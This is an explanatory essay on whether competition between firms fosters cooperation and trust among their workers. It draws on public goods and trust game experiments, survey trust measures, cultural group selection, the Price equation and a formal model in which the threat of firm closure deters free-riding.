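# Competition between firms and the cultural evolution of cooperation inside them

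## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Much of what a firm's workers produce together depends on effort that nobody can order or check. Some economists, and some people who study cultural evolution (how learned habits and norms spread or die out), think that competition between firms encourages this effort. They argue that firms whose workers help one another do better than firms whose workers look after themselves, and that this difference matters more when competition is stronger. Over time, cooperative norms should then spread through an industry, and perhaps into the way its workers treat people in general. But groups that unite against a rival may also come to treat the rival, and outsiders generally, worse.

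### Why free-riding pays

Ten workers share equally in what their team earns. One of them could make an extra effort that would earn the team 100 euros but be as unpleasant for her as losing 20. The team as a whole would gain, but her share of the 100 is only 10, so she does better by not making the effort. The other nine are in the same position when they have a chance to help. Leaving the effort to others while sharing in what the group earns is called free-riding.

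Better contracts solve part of the problem. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982) proved a theorem which, as Rasmusen (1987) restates it, says that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce them to choose the efficient level of effort. In the example above, to make the extra effort worth its full 100 to whoever supplies it, the team would have to pay each of its ten members 100 for every 100 of extra output, which is ten times what it took in. Holmstrom's solution was an owner outside the team who need not pay everything out. For instance, the owner could pay full wages if output reaches a target and keep the proceeds if it falls short. He concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

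But an owner can only enforce a contract about things that a third party could check. No contract covers every warning to a colleague about a mistake, or the care that goes into work nobody will inspect for years, so norms matter for this kind of effort. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2011) base their theory of competition on such unverifiable effort in *Competition Builds Trust*. They point out that if contracts were complete, it would hardly matter what type of worker a firm employed, because suitable penalties would get anyone to take the right actions.

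Experimenters reproduce the problem with a public goods game, in which contributing helps the group but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. In a minimal version, two players receive 10 euros each and decide separately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally. Each euro given becomes 1.50, of which the giver gets back 0.75. If each player either gives everything or keeps everything, they end up with these amounts in euros:

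| | B gives 10 | B gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives 10** | A 15, B 15 | A 7.50, B 17.50 |
| **A gives nothing** | A 17.50, B 7.50 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 2.50 better off by keeping the money, and the same goes for B. If both keep their money, they end up with 10 each, when they could have had 15 each by giving it. With *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, a player gets back *m/n* euros for each euro given, and the dilemma exists whenever *m* is above 1 and *m/n* is below 1. For a fixed multiplier, this return shrinks as the group grows. At a multiplier of 1.5, a player in a group of a hundred gets back 1.5 cents for each euro.

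Many people contribute anyway. Thöni, Tyran and Wengström (2010), in *Microfoundations of Social Capital*, ran the game over the internet with 1,488 Danes in groups of four, with 50 kroner each (about 10 dollars) and a multiplier of 2. In one version, participants stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About 15% were free-riders, who did not want to contribute whatever the others did. Another 69% were conditional cooperators, who were willing to give if others gave. Most of them will stop contributing if they are grouped with free-riders. Two firms could therefore hire from the same pool of people and end up with very different norms. Competition between firms would need such differences in order to favor one norm over another.

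### Competition between firms and competition inside them

Between-firm competition is rivalry between whole firms for customers, profits or survival. Within-firm competition is rivalry between workers in the same firm, for example for a bonus or a promotion. The claim that competition promotes cooperation applies only to between-firm competition, and the two kinds can have opposite effects on cooperation.

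Suppose that a second pair plays the two-player game alongside the first, and the experimenter pays a bonus of 5 euros to each member of the pair with the larger pot, and nothing for a tie. A player whose 10 euros turn a tie into a win loses 2.50 on the contribution and gains 5, so giving now leaves that player 2.50 better off. Suppose instead that the 5-euro bonus goes to whichever member of a pair ends up richer than the other. If B gives, A can give too and finish with 15, or keep the money and finish with 22.50. The temptation to free-ride has tripled, from 2.50 to 7.50. Real firms mix both kinds of reward, as when a sales team competes with a rival company while its members compete for a single promotion. According to *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, which reports a public goods experiment, a key factor is the relative strength of the two kinds.

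Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, compared these two kinds of competition among 25 students who had known each other for six months. They used the trust game, a standard tool in this field. A sender has some money (here 10 yuan) and may pass any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

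With no competition, partners returned 39% of what they received. The experimenters then offered to double the earnings of the three students who earned most, and the share fell to 30%. Senders in these rounds finished with 9.63 yuan on average, less than if they had sent nothing. When the experimenters instead offered every student 5 yuan if the class out-earned another class, the share rose back to 37%. To the researchers' surprise, students sent more under both kinds of competition, perhaps because they expected their classmates to return more than they did.

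This evidence is weak because all 25 students went through the stages in the same order and the other class never played. Rivalry with another class also did not raise trustworthiness above its starting level. Still, the damage from competition inside the group is what one would expect from the incentives, and it is a reason to distrust any study that calls a workplace "competitive" without specifying who competes with whom.

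### What the trust question measures

Much of the evidence about firms comes from a survey question rather than from games. Since 1972, interviewers for the US General Social Survey have asked people whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Researchers call the share who choose the trusting answer generalized trust. It fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and the Pew Research Center (2025) also found 34% in a 2023-24 poll.

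It is less clear what the answers mean. *Trust Games and Beyond*, which reviews the laboratory work, discusses the complaint that the two options are not opposites, since a person can think well of most people and still be careful.

Researchers have tested the question's validity by having people answer it and then play the trust game for money, with conflicting results. In 2000 Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that Harvard students who gave the trusting answer did not send more money but returned more. In 2003 Ernst Fehr and colleagues found that people in a representative German sample who gave the trusting answer sent more but did not return more.

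Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, in *Understanding Trust*, tried to find out what the trust question measures by studying 502 MBA students in Chicago. Each student had 50 dollars to send to a partner, and predicted how much the partner would return for every possible transfer, with extra pay for accurate predictions. Students who gave trusting answers expected their partners to return more, but only for large transfers, where the sender had something to lose. This suggests that the question measures a belief about other people. The students also tended to predict others' behavior from their own, which may be why the answers sometimes correlate with the respondent's own trustworthiness too.

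Thöni and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Denmark. People who gave the trusting answer were no more optimistic than anyone else about what others would do, but they contributed more at any given level of optimism. In *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?*, Johnson and Mislin used data from replications of the trust game and found that survey trust correlates with the amounts people send but not with the amounts they return.

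The survey answers probably mix what people expect of others with what they are willing to do themselves, along with a lot of noise. *Trust Games and Beyond* finds at most a weak link between survey answers and how people play the trust game. The answers may be good enough for comparing large groups of workers across industries, but they are a poor guide to any one person.

Researchers use the question to capture trust in people the respondent does not know (Landesvatter and Bauer 2024, *How valid are trust survey measures*), so it does not measure trust in colleagues. Choi and Storr (2020), in *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, distinguish this from interpersonal trust, which is trust in known individuals. Respondents may not make the same distinction. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* calls this the "radius problem", meaning uncertainty over how wide a circle people picture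 when they hear "most people". In *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, respondents answered the question and then immediately reported who had come to mind.

Even if workers in competitive industries do give more trusting answers, inferring that they cooperate more at work requires assuming that people who spend their days among cooperative colleagues come to think better of strangers. Francois and colleagues state this assumption openly, and ProSocial World's *Does competition increase trust* presents it as a prediction about how people treat strangers outside work. The assumption is plausible but easy to overlook. The University of British Columbia headlined its press release for a later paper by the same economists *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers*, but the survey measured trust in most people.

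Workers who trusted only each other would presumably answer the survey question about trust by saying that you can't be too careful. A rise in generalized trust is therefore some evidence against the fear that competition makes people hostile to outsiders in general, though it doesn't show how they feel about rival firms.

### Group selection and an old quarrel about markets

Cultural group selection is the spread of learned norms because groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. It spreads habits, such as helping a new colleague, that put the individual at some disadvantage but help the group compete, and it doesn't require genetic change.

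The theory is meant to explain why people cooperate with strangers, and it remains disputed. Arizona State University's news item *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes the theory as controversial, even though it covers a study whose results supported it. *The origins of human prosociality*, by Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, applies the theory to firms and reports that people whose firms face more competition are more trusting.

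This question belongs to a much older argument about what markets do to people. Montesquieu held in the eighteenth century that markets foster the trust that makes societies work. In 1908 the sociologist Georg Simmel added the condition that rivals must compete for customers. Adam Smith expected commerce to loosen family ties while colleagues came to feel like brothers. Others were more pessimistic. As Choi and Storr recount, Marx thought that market activity estranged people from one another, Karl Polanyi feared that self-regulating markets would destroy the substance of society, and Max Weber considered the market the most impersonal relationship people can enter. Early experiments gave the pessimists some support. In a 1998 review that Francois and colleagues cite, Samuel Bowles found that the closer an experiment came to the competitive ideal, the less regard participants showed for others.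 But such experiments do not test competition between whole groups, which the modern claim is about. In a column for VoxEU, Francois and his co-authors side with Montesquieu but call their view a hunch.

Evidence can get at the modern claim through three questions:

1. Does competition between firms raise cooperation inside them? Trust surveys, workplace studies and experiments with competing groups all bear on this, though each measures something a little different.
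2. Is selection the reason? Selection changes an industry by changing which firms survive and grow, while adaptation changes the firms that are already there. Managers under pressure might reorganise the work, and workers afraid for their jobs might pull together, without a single firm closing. An industry could become more cooperative either way.
3. Does hostility to outsiders come with it? In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than others, without necessarily wishing the others harm. Out-group hostility is a willingness to harm them. A firm could have plenty of favouritism and no hostility at all, and the difference matters most where outsiders have a great deal to lose, as they may with the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

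## How selection among firms could spread cooperative norms

Free-riders do better than their helpful colleagues inside every firm, and people tend to copy successful behavior, so cooperation should die out. Selection among firms could reverse this if cooperative firms outdo others by a large enough margin. Much of the theory concerns how large that margin must be and what might shrink it.

### Three routes

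Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, describe three ways a norm that benefits a group can spread. All of them could operate among firms.

Less cooperative firms may lose customers and fail or grow slowly, while cooperative firms take on staff, open branches and produce spin-offs. The industry can then become more cooperative without any worker changing her behavior. This process can be very slow. Soltis and colleagues (1995) used the rate at which groups in Papua New Guinea died out to estimate that a beneficial trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups, though firms presumably turn over much faster than those groups did.

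Firms may also copy their more successful rivals, which spreads norms faster because no firm has to fail first. Copying is strictly a form of adaptation, but researchers still count it as cultural group selection because differences in success between groups drive the change. If an industry becomes more cooperative without any firm closing, that is therefore evidence against selection in the narrow sense, but not against cultural group selection more broadly.

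Finally, people may move to successful firms and take up the norms they find there. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), players chose between an institution that allowed sanctions and one that did not. They were averse to sanctions at first, but eventually all of them chose the institution that allowed sanctions.

In the history of synthetic dyes, which Richerson and colleagues take from Murmann, successful firms grew and others copied them. British firms came first. German firms then lobbied their provincial governments to pay for research chemists at universities, hired the chemists' students, and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated the world market. Decades later, British and American firms and governments copied the German approach on a large scale. However, this example shows the spread of a way of organising research rather than a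 habit of helping colleagues.

For competition between firms to spread cooperative norms, firms must differ in their norms, and the differences must last long enough to affect which firms succeed. The norms must also persist when staff change, so newcomers have to adopt the firm's habits instead of keeping their own. Finally, the norms must noticeably affect a firm's success. If patents or luck determine which firms survive, selection will do little to spread cooperative norms.

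These conditions partly conflict. Copying requires outsiders to see what makes a firm successful, but a norm that outsiders can easily see and copy won't distinguish a firm for long. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that much of the know-how behind a firm's success is tacit, meaning it lies in people's skills and how they work together. Such know-how keeps firms different, but it can spread only slowly, mostly as the firms that have it grow and produce spin-offs. Klepper and Sleeper found in 2005 that spin-offs in the laser industry inherited their parent companies' capacities.

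### The Price equation

Cooperation can decline in every firm and still rise across the industry, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *A group selection perspective on economic behavior, institutions and organizations* (van den Bergh and Gowdy, 2009) gives a numerical example. One group has seven members, two of whom have some trait, and another has four, three of whom have it. The first group shrinks to four members, one with the trait, and the second grows to seven, five with the trait. The share with the trait falls from 29% to 25% in the first group and from 75% to 71% in the second, but rises from 45% to 55% in the whole population.

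The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. In words, the change in an industry's share of cooperators equals the gain from cooperative firms outgrowing the others, plus the average change inside firms. In symbols:

Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *W* + E(*w* × Δ*p*) / *W*

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a firm, and Δ*p* is the change in that share over one period. The firm's growth factor is *w*, so a firm with *w* = 1.2 grows by 20%. *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole industry, and *W* is the average growth factor. Cov is the covariance, which is large when the firms with the most cooperators also grow fastest. E is the average over firms. Both weight each firm by its starting size.

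In a simple example, two firms have 100 workers each. In one, 80% of workers cooperate, and in the other 20% do. Free-riding spreads by 5 percentage points per period in both. The cooperative firm has a growth factor of 1.2 and its rival 0.9, so each is 0.15 from the average of 1.05. Each is also 30 points from the average share of cooperators, 50%. The covariance between growth and cooperation is 0.15 × 0.30, or 0.045, and dividing by 1.05 gives a between-firm gain in cooperation of 4.3 points. This is less than the 5 points lost to free-riding, so cooperation falls slightly. With growth factors of 1.4 and 0.7, the gain is 10 points and cooperation rises.

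| Cooperators at the start | Growth factors | Between-firm gain (points) | Change inside firms (points) | Industry share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 1.2 and 0.9 | +4.3 | −5 | 49.3% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.225 and 0.875 | +5 | −5 | 50% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.4 and 0.7 | +10 | −5 | 55% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.4 and 0.7 | +3.3 | −5 | 48.3% |
| 80% and 20%, recruits keep their old habits | 1.4 and 0.7 | +10 | −9.8 | 50.2% |

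Just to keep cooperation steady, the more cooperative firm has to grow by more than a fifth per period while the other shrinks by an eighth. If the firms start out more alike, at 60% and 40%, even the large growth gap is not enough.

In the earlier rows of the table, the 40 people whom the growing firm hires take up its norms, so 75% of them cooperate, like their new colleagues. In the last row, they keep their old habits, and half of them cooperate, as in the population they came from. Nearly all of the gain in the industry's cooperation then disappears, because the firm grows without passing on its norms.

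Even strong selection among firms can increase cooperation only temporarily. If the conditions in the third row continued, the industry's share of cooperators would peak at about 58% after three periods and then fall. By then the more cooperative firm would employ nine in ten workers, and free-riding would still be spreading inside it. Cooperation can last only if new and different firms keep appearing or something inside firms limits free-riding.

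Richerson and colleagues rearrange the equation to find how much groups must differ for a costly norm to spread. They measure this difference by *F*, the fraction of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. *F* is 0 if groups do not differ, and 1 if groups differ but the members of each are identical. In the example of the two firms, it starts at 0.36. A costly norm spreads if its benefit to the group is more than (1 − *F*)/*F* times its cost to the individual. The benefit must exceed 99 times the cost when *F* is 0.01, but only 9 times when *F* is 0.1, so even small differences between groups can greatly reduce the benefit required.

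In survey data on beliefs and behavior, the same researchers found values above 0.01 for neighbouring groups of every kind they compared, and above 0.6 for some traits. The values for genes are about a tenth as large, so the researchers think group selection works better on culture than on genes. But they compared nations and political, ethnic and religious groups, and two firms that hire from the same town may well be more alike than two nations.

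The number and size of the groups matter too. Van den Bergh and Gowdy report a result by Traulsen and Nowak (2006) for groups that split when they reach a maximum size. If no one moves between groups, cooperation can evolve when the ratio of its benefit to its cost exceeds 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum size and *m* the number of groups. The ratio must exceed 1.2 with 50 groups of at most 10 members, and 201 with 5 groups of at most 1,000. If anything similar holds for firms, this kind of selection is unlikely to spread cooperation in an industry with a few very large companies.

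### Bookkeeping and causes

The Price equation describes any change between two dates, whatever caused it. Van den Bergh and Gowdy warn that it does not prove that group selection is possible or effective in practice. In a commentary on Richerson and colleagues, Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp accept that cultural group selection is plausible, but think that its defenders have not shown it acting on any single trait.

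Barclay and Krupp object that a group can do well merely because its members do. A herd of fast deer is also a fast herd, but evolution favors the speed of each deer. Similarly, a firm could outgrow its rivals because it employs many productive people who would do well anywhere. The calculation would still count the gain as an effect of differences between firms. Barclay and Krupp contrast this with a battleship that sinks with everyone on board, where each sailor's fate depends on the group's. They consider such cases rare among humans.

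When a firm goes bankrupt, careful and careless workers lose their jobs together. But most of them find other jobs, and they may take their habits with them. To show that selection among firms spreads cooperative norms, a study would need more than a correlation between cooperation and growth. It would have to show that a shared norm caused the firm's success and that new staff learned the norm there.

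### The case for firms as units of cultural selection

Firms have many of the features the theory needs. Richerson and colleagues treat business competition as an important and typically peaceful form of cultural group selection. New employees learn a firm's culture through formal and informal socialisation, and that culture becomes part of how they see themselves. The researchers conclude that selection among cultures will occur where cultural differences affect success.

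Van den Bergh and Gowdy build on Nelson and Winter's idea of a routine, a pattern of work that skilled people carry out together. No one person, not even the boss, knows all of it. If it breaks down, it is hard to restore, because it depends on trust and mutual understanding that took time to develop. A routine can therefore outlast the people who started it. Van den Bergh and Gowdy also describe a school of thought in which organisations settle on a structure early and rarely change it, so an industry changes mainly as new organisations replace old ones. If norms are that rigid, firms will stay different long enough for selection among them to act on those differences.

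Stoelhorst, in *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm*, treats the firm as a way to get people who depend on each other to cooperate, whereas most theories treat it as an alternative to buying and selling on a market. The law helps firms compete as groups. Legal personhood lets a company own its assets and make contracts in its own name, so it can compete and survive largely independently of its members. A public company also keeps the capital that shareholders put in. Stoelhorst argues that these inventions established competition between groups as a legal fact. They also made membership part-time, temporary and voluntary, which lets firms grow large but must make it harder for them to keep their norms.

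Johnson, Price and Van Vugt (2013) conclude in *Darwin's invisible hand* that comparing the market to a Darwinian struggle implies group selection when firms are what survive or fail. Group selection favors altruism and the suppression of self-interest, although people often make the comparison to defend self-interest.

Van den Bergh and Gowdy recount an experiment with hens that shows why the unit of selection matters. A breeder who selects the hens that individually lay the most eggs ignores how they treat their cage-mates. Muir reported in 1996 that selecting whole groups raised egg production per group by 160% compared with unselected hens, and that the birds became less aggressive. However, this was selection on genes, with a breeder in full control.

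Johnson and colleagues are right that selection among firms pushes in a different direction from selection among individuals. The two-firm example shows that the net effect depends on the size of each, and there is no general reason to expect selection among firms to be stronger.

Stoelhorst and Richerson (2013) argue in *A naturalistic theory of economic organization* that people's instincts for group life evolved in much smaller groups, and that modern firms sustain large-scale cooperation through cultural "work-arounds". In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Theory of the Firm*, Cordes, Richerson and colleagues (2006) model how employees learn from one another, favoring some behaviors over others, and how an entrepreneur can use this learning to shape what they do. The entrepreneur can therefore help create the differences between firms on which selection acts.

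### Staff turnover and imitation

An old objection to group selection is that groups do not stay different. People who change jobs bring habits with them, and firms that copy each other become more alike. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that all three of their routes reduce the differences between groups that the routes rely on.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, tested how serious this is with a large set of simulations. Their simulated people lived in groups of 24, and either 8 or 16 members of each group moved to another group each generation. They played a game in which one player gives part of an endowment to another, who then decides how much to give back, and each transfer doubles in value. Groups also competed, and those with more resources were more likely to win.

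Competition between groups rarely produced much cooperation by itself. It did so only if fewer people moved between groups, even small differences in resources decided which group won, and the steps of the life cycle came in a particular order. Groups usually became very similar quickly. Even when they differed, cooperative groups sometimes competed with each other, so one's gain was another's loss. Something similar could happen if a cooperative firm's spin-offs mainly took customers from one another.

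Repeated dealings between the same people did not reliably support cooperation either, which is more surprising because reciprocity is the standard explanation for cooperation. The researchers trace the failure to a strategy they call ambiguous reciprocity, which most earlier models left out. An ambiguous reciprocator gives a stingy partner a little more than she received and a generous partner a little less. Once everyone in a group is generous, it hardly matters how strongly each person would respond to stinginess, so these responses drift, and after a little drift ambiguous reciprocators can invade. People who always give back less than they got then displace them, and cooperation collapses. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

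Cooperation evolved in a model that combined repeated interaction with competition between groups. In a University of Zurich news release (2024), Efferson explains that repeated interaction creates an incentive to cooperate but leaves cooperation fragile, and that group competition stabilises it. Participants in an experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved as the combined model predicts. They responded to generosity in ways that built up cooperation with members of their own group but eroded it with outsiders.

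Many workplaces meet both conditions, since colleagues deal with each other every day and their firms compete, so the result is encouraging for the claim about firms. But the model describes how dispositions evolve over many generations. It can't show how fast norms would change in an industry, or whether turnover in real firms is low enough for the result to apply.

Richerson and colleagues argue that groups can stay culturally different even when people move between them, because newcomers copy the majority, members punish those who break the rules, and many people imitate the same few prestigious figures. This is plausible for firms, which can also choose whom they hire. However, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2019), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, report that formal models have generally failed to show that copying the majority helps cooperation spread, while copying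 prestigious people does better. If so, a respected founder who helps her colleagues may do more to spread cooperation within a firm than a general tendency to fit in.

### Managers who plan

Unlike tribes, firms have personnel departments, and a manager who wants more cooperation can pay team bonuses, change who works with whom, or fire free-riders without waiting for competitors to go bankrupt. Van den Bergh and Gowdy concede that groups change through deliberate planning as well as selection, so economic change is likely to involve both.

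Selection among firms can matter even when managers choose every policy deliberately, because managers often don't know what will work. If they try different policies and the market rewards some of them, selection helps determine which policies spread. Incentive schemes also reach only the effort that somebody can check, and the theory is mainly about effort that nobody can check. Managers can influence that effort too, by example and by whom they hire, but much less precisely.

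Neither answer shows that selection is necessary. Good managers who foresee what competition will require could make an industry more cooperative without it. The theory doesn't determine how often this happens, because that depends on how much managers know and how easily they can change a firm's norms. Distinguishing the two processes requires evidence on which firms survive and which ones change.

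### Self-interest under good rules

The most far-reaching objection is that cooperation may not need to be explained as a sacrifice. Powers and colleagues argue that people play both an economic game, in which they work, trade and share, and a political game, in which they can bargain to change the rules of the economic one. If those rules include suitable monitoring and penalties, cooperating becomes the best choice even for a selfish person. The researchers review experiments and conclude that people respond strongly to material incentives, and that better rules are enough to explain cooperation in large societies.

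Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand make a similar point in another commentary on Richerson and colleagues. They agree that culture evolves, but think that selection among individuals is often sufficient. For instance, group members might vote on how much everyone must contribute to a common pot, with the median vote binding on all. In the two-player game with a multiplier of 1.5, if both players must give the same amount, each gets back 1.50 euros for every euro they give, so selfish players would vote to contribute everything.

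Amir and her co-authors also explain why people sometimes cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. People internalise whatever usually works in their daily lives and apply it out of habit in unusual situations. In an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand (2015), participants first interacted under rules that rewarded either cooperation or selfishness, and then played one-off anonymous games. Those from the selfish environment were far less generous, but only if they tended to rely on intuition. The experiment, which involved no selection among groups, supports the assumption that cooperative workplaces can change how people treat strangers.

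Barclay and Krupp add that apparent cultural differences may be sensible responses to different circumstances. They cite work by Yamagishi and colleagues (2008) in which behavioral differences between collectivist and individualist cultures could disappear once people in both had the same expectations. Likewise, a worker who becomes more helpful after changing jobs may have learned a new norm, or may have noticed that her new colleagues return favors.

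These arguments weaken the claim that cultural group selection is essential, but they are compatible with a more modest version of it. A group could often settle into more than one stable pattern. For example, everybody in one firm might help newcomers and think badly of anyone who doesn't, while in another firm nobody helps, and anyone who tried would fall behind with her own work. No worker in either firm gains by acting differently on her own. Self-interest therefore explains why each pattern lasts, but not why a firm has one rather than the other. Powers and colleagues accept that competition between groups can favor the patterns in which people do better on average, without anyone acting against their own interest.

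In the Price equation, this removes the loss of cooperation inside firms. If free-riding no longer spreads, cooperation rises whenever cooperative firms grow even slightly faster than the others, so the two-firm example no longer needs growth gaps of a third or more. The modest version is therefore easier to believe than the one in which selection among firms has to outpace a steady spread of free-riding. But it requires something that makes cooperation worthwhile for workers, which could be rules, the good opinion of colleagues, or the fear of losing their jobs if the firm closes.

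## A model in which the threat of closure deters free-riding

In a 2011 model by Francois and colleagues, even a selfish worker has a reason to make an effort, because her firm might otherwise close. Competition makes a badly performing firm more likely to close, and everyone who works there loses their pay if it does. Competition has this effect without making workers care more about each other.

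### The set-up

Each firm employs *N* workers. Trustworthy workers always make an effort that nobody can verify, and free-riders never do. The effort costs a worker *c*, measured in the same units as pay. If at least one worker makes the effort, the firm always survives and pays its staff. If nobody does, the firm closes with probability γ and pays nobody, and otherwise it survives and pays as usual. The probability γ represents the strength of competition. Instead of working for a firm, workers can earn *W* in another way, such as self-employment, that doesn't require this effort.

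A firm can't tell trustworthy workers from free-riders, so it pays everyone the same wage and hires at random from those who apply. Workers first choose an industry and then become trustworthy or free-riding, depending on which pays better over a lifetime. If both pay equally well, a newcomer copies a randomly chosen person. Only some workers get a chance to reconsider in each period, so norms respond to incentives with a delay. The economists compare this to following a rule of thumb for a while before reviewing it.

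### How many workers contribute

A trustworthy worker knows that her own effort makes her firm sound, so she is certain to receive the wage and to bear the cost *c*. She will take the job only if the wage minus *c* is at least *W*, and the firm has no reason to offer more than it must, so the wage is *W* + *c*.

A free-rider saves the cost *c* but may lose the wage. That can happen only if none of her *N* − 1 colleagues contributes. If φ is the trustworthy share of workers in the industry, all her colleagues are free-riders with probability (1 − φ)^(*N* − 1), and the firm then closes with probability γ. Free-riding and contributing pay equally well when her expected loss equals the cost of the effort:

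(*W* + *c*) × γ × (1 − φ)^(*N* − 1) = *c*

Solving for the trustworthy share gives:

φ = 1 − [*c* / ((*W* + *c*)γ)]^(1/(*N* − 1))

The industry tends to return to this share. When more workers than this contribute, free-riding is safe enough that newcomers take it up, and when fewer do, it is risky enough that they prefer to contribute.

The formula applies only when γ is above *c*/(*W* + *c*). Below this threshold, a worker does better by free-riding even if all her colleagues free-ride too, because the expected loss is smaller than the cost of the effort. Nobody contributes, and a small increase in competition doesn't change that. Above the threshold, the trustworthy share rises with competition. In survey data, trust should therefore be unrelated to competition in sheltered industries and should rise with it in the others.

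Suppose that *W* is 4 and *c* is 1. The wage is then 5 and the threshold is 0.2. The trustworthy share depends on competition and on the size of the firm as follows:

| Workers per firm | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 16% | 29% |
| 50 | 0 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

In a firm of five at γ = 0.4, a free-rider's four colleagues are all free-riders with probability 0.5, in which case the firm closes with probability 0.4. She therefore loses her wage of 5 with probability 0.2, an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of the effort she avoids. At γ = 0.8, a firm of free-riders is twice as likely to close, but her colleagues are all free-riders only half as often, so her risk is still 0.2. Free-riders and cooperators both end up with 4 on average, the same as they could earn elsewhere, so competition makes workers more trustworthy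 without making them better off.

### The problem of large firms

Doubling γ from 0.4 to 0.8 nearly doubles the trustworthy share in a firm of five, but going from five workers to 2,000 cuts that share by a factor of more than 400. The average number of contributors per firm hardly changes with size. At γ = 0.4, it is 0.8 in the small firm and 0.7 in the large one. The firm needs only one contributor, and the more colleagues a worker has, the more likely someone else will contribute. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

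In an appendix, Francois and colleagues let the firm need more than one contributor, and conclude that their main results still hold as long as it needs fewer than its whole staff. But there is then always an outcome in which everyone free-rides, no matter how strong competition is, because a lone contributor can't save the firm. There is also an outcome with many contributors, but only if competition is strong enough.

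If a firm of five needs two contributors, their equation puts the threshold at about 0.41, twice as high as before. At γ = 0.4, where 16% of workers used to contribute, nobody does. At γ = 0.8, the share is 51% instead of 29%, but an industry that starts with almost no contributors will never get there. (The appendix describes the share as decreasing with competition. This is a slip, since the derivatives in its own proof imply that the share increases.)

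Large firms do even worse if the number of contributors they need grows with their staff. Suppose a firm of 2,000 needs 1,000 contributors. One worker's effort then matters only if exactly 999 others contribute, which has a probability of at most 1.8%. Firms that often fail have to pay more to attract staff, but at γ = 0.8 the wage can't go above 25. Effort is therefore worth at most 25 × 0.8 × 1.8%, or 0.36, which is less than its cost of 1, so nobody contributes.

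So the fear of closure can't by itself explain why people in a large company help each other. This explanation is more plausible for small groups whose jobs depend on their own results, such as the staff of a shop that its parent company may shut. There, *N* is the number of people in the shop, however large the company is.

### Incentives and selection

The economists call a contributor's lower risk of closure the "group selection" effect, and the effort a free-rider saves the "individual selection" effect. Despite these names, the model is a theory of adaptation, in which cooperation spreads because workers adopt the type with the higher expected pay. Successful firms can't spread their norms, because firms last for one period and so can't grow, copy a rival or pass on their habits. They hire at random, so firms in the same industry differ only by luck. When a firm closes, its workers lose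 a period's pay but stay in the industry.

The between-firm term of the Price equation would still be positive, since firms with a contributor do better. But a contributor has an advantage only because her effort protects her own wage, so a selfish worker who understood the odds would also contribute.

Selection in the narrow sense would spread cooperation through the failure of uncooperative firms, so one would expect faster change where more firms fail. In the 2011 model's five-worker example, 20% of firms close in each period at the threshold, but only 14% do at γ = 0.8, because more firms have a contributor. Above the threshold, then, stronger competition goes with more trustworthy workers and fewer closures, because the threat of closure changes how workers behave.

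Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele later presented the same claim in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, without a formal model and as a case of cultural group selection. They rely on the same three routes as Richerson and colleagues (failure or growth, copying, and migration), so their theory differs from the one in the model. Both theories predict that workers in more competitive industries are more trusting, so we can't use that correlation to decide between them. It would help to know whether firms in the same industry keep different norms for years, as cultural group selection requires, or differ only by chance.

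The model also contains little rivalry. The strength of competition is a fixed probability, and no firm gains when another closes. A strict bank that cut off credit to failing firms would have the same effect as a competitor. Workers in the model therefore have no reason to harm a rival, and we can't use it to predict whether they would if they had one. In an experiment by Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), reported in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, a group's survival did depend on the other groups, because the lowest-earning groups had to stop playing. Contributions were very high.

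### When competition weakens effort

Francois and colleagues acknowledge that competition can increase free-riding in richer models. They wanted to isolate one mechanism, and they mention a model by the economist Klaus Schmidt that contains several.

Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, studies how hard managers work. Competition makes the firm more likely to go into liquidation, which encourages managers to work harder. But it also lowers the firm's profits, which may make it less worthwhile for the owner to pay for high effort. Schmidt identifies conditions under which competition always increases effort, but in general the effect could go either way. In one of his examples, managers work harder as the first competitors enter a monopolist's market, but less hard once there are too many.

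Some invented numbers show how this can happen. The owner of a monopoly would gain 50 from a manager's extra effort, but the manager feels safe and wants a bonus of 60, so the owner doesn't pay. With a few competitors, the effort is worth 40 to the owner, and the manager, who now fears for the firm, will accept 30, so the owner pays. With many competitors, the effort is worth only 15, and even a frightened manager wants 20, so the owner again doesn't pay.

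The 2011 model rules this out by assuming that any firm that survives, even an unsound one, earns enough to pay every worker *W* + *c*, and that competition never reduces what a firm earns. This is a strong assumption for industries with thin margins. But low profits may not last. If they drive some firms out, each remaining firm has more customers, and effort becomes worth paying for again.

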